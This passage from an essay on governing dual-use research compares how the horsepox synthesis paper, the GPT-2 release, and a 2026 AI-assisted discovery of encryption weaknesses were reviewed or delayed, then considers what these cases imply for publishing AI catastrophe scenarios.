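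Lentzos (2018), in *How do we control dangerous biological research?*, describes three possible checks on the horsepox paper. US rules on risky research did not require the university to review the work, because horsepox was not on the list of dangerous organisms. The rules also applied only to research funded by the US government, and a drug company, Tonix, funded this work. Two leading journals rejected the paper. The journal *PLOS One* sent it to a committee on research with possible harmful uses, and published it in January 2018 after the committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

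Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, explain that they told the World Health Organization about their plans, obtained their university's approval and took a legal review into account. At their request, four Canadian federal agencies also evaluated the paper, which was then published in a final version guided by the agencies' comments.

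A month after publication, Gregory Lewis asked in *Horsepox synthesis* (2018) whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. Lentzos quotes his central example, in which 100 well-meaning scientists each decide alone whether to make the virus. In a group this large, someone is likely to go ahead even when the harm is great. With V* = −2, each scientist has only about a 2 percent chance of going ahead, but the chance that at least one of the 100 will is 90 percent.

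The real number was probably much smaller than 100, since few laboratories had the skill, the money and a reason to make horsepox. Journals reject papers for many reasons, so the two rejections are not clear evidence of the curse either. But the researchers were free to try a third journal, and several experts later argued that the *PLOS* committee had judged wrongly.

How much the paper would help someone recreate smallpox is also disputed. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall concluded in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that such work would remain technically difficult even after publication, which limits who could misuse it. Noyce and Evans likewise write that the work takes advanced training and facilities that few people have, and that talented scientists do not need a blueprint. But some people may have enough skill to follow a published example without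 being able to work everything out alone. The risk from publication depends mostly on how many such people there are and whether any of them want to do harm.

Lentzos wants researchers, funders and publishers to prove that risky work is not dangerous before it goes ahead. She also wants groups to make these decisions openly. Deciding as a group would reduce the unilateralist's curse, but her standard of proof could block almost anything, because nobody can prove that new biological research will never cause harm.

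Tonix later funded the synthesis of vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (Koblentz, 2020) reports that almost nobody seemed to notice when the company announced it in January 2020. Vaccinia is the virus in modern smallpox vaccines and many laboratories keep it, so the second announcement may have added little danger. Critics may also have felt there was less left to protect.

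### GPT-2 and the student who held back

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text in fluent English. Fluent machine writing was new to most people then. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it released only a small version and gave some outside researchers access to larger ones to study possible misuse.

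Many AI researchers objected. Some thought the company was seeking publicity, and others pointed out that a capable team could build the same model from the published description. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained a copy of the full model and would release it. He thought the danger was exaggerated and that people would be better prepared if they could try such a system.

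OpenAI staff and others discussed the plan with him, and he decided against it. He still did not think GPT-2 was very dangerous, but he had come to believe that someone would eventually build a model that was, and that developers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's caution before then. His copy also turned out to be weaker than the original.

In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released their own copy of the full-size model. They argued that anyone could do the same for about $50,000 in computing costs. OpenAI, which had been releasing larger versions in stages, published the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

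Persuading Leahy delayed the release of a full-size copy of GPT-2 by about two months. It is unclear whether the delay did any good, because GPT-2 seems to have done little harm after its release. The nine months between OpenAI's announcement and the full release gave researchers some time to study the model and build tools for detecting its output, but most independent researchers could not test the company's claims about it during that time.

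In 2020 Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a group that built and released open language models, so he had not come to oppose open release in general. He later co-founded Conjecture, which published its internal policy on information hazards.

### Weaknesses in encryption

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

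The companies had reported the findings to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On 2 December, the government urged organizations to move to the newer standards more quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and promised stronger safeguards to keep their models from helping with new attacks. They planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

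Anthropic's researchers had published some such work openly. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks, one on HAWK, a proposed method of digital signature, and the other on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, whereas publishing the later findings might have exposed working systems.

The government seems to have asked for more than secrecy. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, confirms the request but says it was unclear whether every company complied. The two companies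 did not mention a pause in their statement. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at important findings.

VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared, in part, that China could steal the research. He thinks the government acted sensibly and that the NSA is the only federal agency with enough technical skill for the job. But the NSA's work includes breaking codes, so it might benefit if a weakness stays secret.

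The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports telling governments and specialists about a dangerous finding first, so that they have time to assess it and repair what they can. But she opposes slowing legitimate research, because cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it, and because no one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on that interest. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement.

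Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert quoted in the Reuters story, was blunter: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Two companies had already made such discoveries separately, which supports his point. But even temporary secrecy will have been useful if most important systems move to the new standards before anyone else finds the weaknesses.

### Who was covered, and what the delay cost

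The table compares the cases. The delays are approximate.

| Case | Were all possible publishers covered? | What review changed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb article | No, only the magazine | Nothing lasting | 6 months |
| Recombinant DNA | Nearly all | Added safety rules | 7 months for the first pause, longer for riskier work |
| Journals' 2003 statement | No, authors could go elsewhere | Rarely stopped a paper | Little for most papers |
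| H5N1 papers | Both known teams | Clearer papers, but full details | 5 to 6 months after the board's first advice |
| Horsepox paper | No | Some of the text | Unclear |
| GPT-2 | No | One student kept his copy private | 9 months for the full model |
| Encryption weaknesses | Not outside the United States | Methods still secret in early December 2026 | Nearly 2 months of research at Anthropic, according to one source |

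Review covered nearly everyone only when the people who could act were few and easy to find. In 1974, Berg's committee could reach most of the relevant laboratories with one letter. The court in 1979 had far more power than the committee but could not issue an order against people it did not know about. The encryption case falls between these two. The leading American companies are few and already talk to the government, but laboratories in other countries have no reason to do what the NSA wants.

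In most of these cases, review delayed a release or changed its form but did not prevent it. This may make review look weaker than it is, because we mostly know about cases in which the information came out. If laboratories agreed to withhold a dangerous result and did so, historians would have no case to describe. The researchers who reportedly threw away their viruses may be examples of successful withholding.

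Some delays were more useful than others. Scientists used the year after Berg's letter to develop safety rules, and companies can use the months before an attack becomes public to replace weak encryption. The six-month delay that the court imposed in 1979 gave the government no comparable opportunity, because it could not change how a hydrogen bomb works or take away the physics that other countries already knew.

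Delay can also prevent people from discovering that they were wrong. Lewis and colleagues describe a supposedly new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. The researchers who reported it believed that no existing antitoxin worked against it, so they asked to publish without its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed. Without the sequence, few other laboratories could work on a treatment. When some of them eventually received samples, their results contradicted the earlier findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins. They published these results in 2016, about two years after the first papers. Secrecy had limited the outside checks that might have corrected the earlier findings sooner.

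A pause in research can do more harm than a delay in publishing, because the people who pause also stop learning. According to estimates cited in the Reuters story, Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that is right and Chinese laboratories kept working on the same problems, a pause of nearly two months would use up almost two thirds of the lead. The comparison is rough, since a lead in general ability may not be a lead in cryptography.

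### How scenarios differ

Most of these disputes were about instructions, or something close to them: how a bomb works, which mutations matter, how to break a code. An AI catastrophe scenario consists mostly of arguments and images. Lewis and colleagues suggest asking how much a piece of information adds to what is already widely available, and who would benefit. Publishing a simple, unreported weakness in hospital software would help an amateur most, because a well-equipped state could probably find it anyway, while a less capable attacker might never do so.

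A text without instructions can still do harm by directing attention. Lewis and colleagues give two examples. When countries renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan concluded that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and began its own program. Decades later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to look into it. The government's warning in December 2026 described no attack, yet Reuters reported that it set off a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography. Scenario writers can also draw attention to a danger, though their readers may include people who could prevent it.

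AI catastrophe scenarios can be harder to edit for safety than scientific papers. Reviewers can remove a method from a paper and keep its conclusion, as the board reviewing the H5N1 papers first tried to do, and researchers can announce that an encryption scheme is weak without explaining how to break it. A scenario writer can likewise leave out a method of attack. But if the danger is that a vivid account of mass unemployment will frighten investors, a reviewer cannot cut the frightening part without cutting the scenario itself.

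Scenario writers can publish without anyone's approval. Noyce and Evans had to clear their work with their university and find a journal, and the flu researchers had a funder that could ask for a review. *AI 2027* needed only a website, and Citrini needed only its newsletter. The court in 1979 relied on a law about nuclear secrets, and no similar law covers invented stories about AI. Scenario writers therefore have to rely on voluntary agreement, as the biologists did in 1974, but there are thousands of possible authors instead of a small number of laboratories. Leahy's case may be closer to the scenario writers' situation. A few conversations changed his decision but had no effect on two people elsewhere who disagreed.

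People who object to a scenario should also consider whether to do so publicly. Lewis and colleagues warn that loud public criticism of a release spreads the dangerous information further and shows malicious readers which ideas experts fear most. A private message to the author avoids both problems, at least until the scenario is published.

Lewis and colleagues recommend looking for hazards before the work begins, but the H5N1 board and the *PLOS* committee saw papers only after the experiments were complete. By then, the researchers had spent years on the work and wanted credit for it. Scenario writers have an advantage over the scientists because they can describe an idea to a few people in a paragraph before writing the story, when it would still be easy to drop the idea or change its subject.
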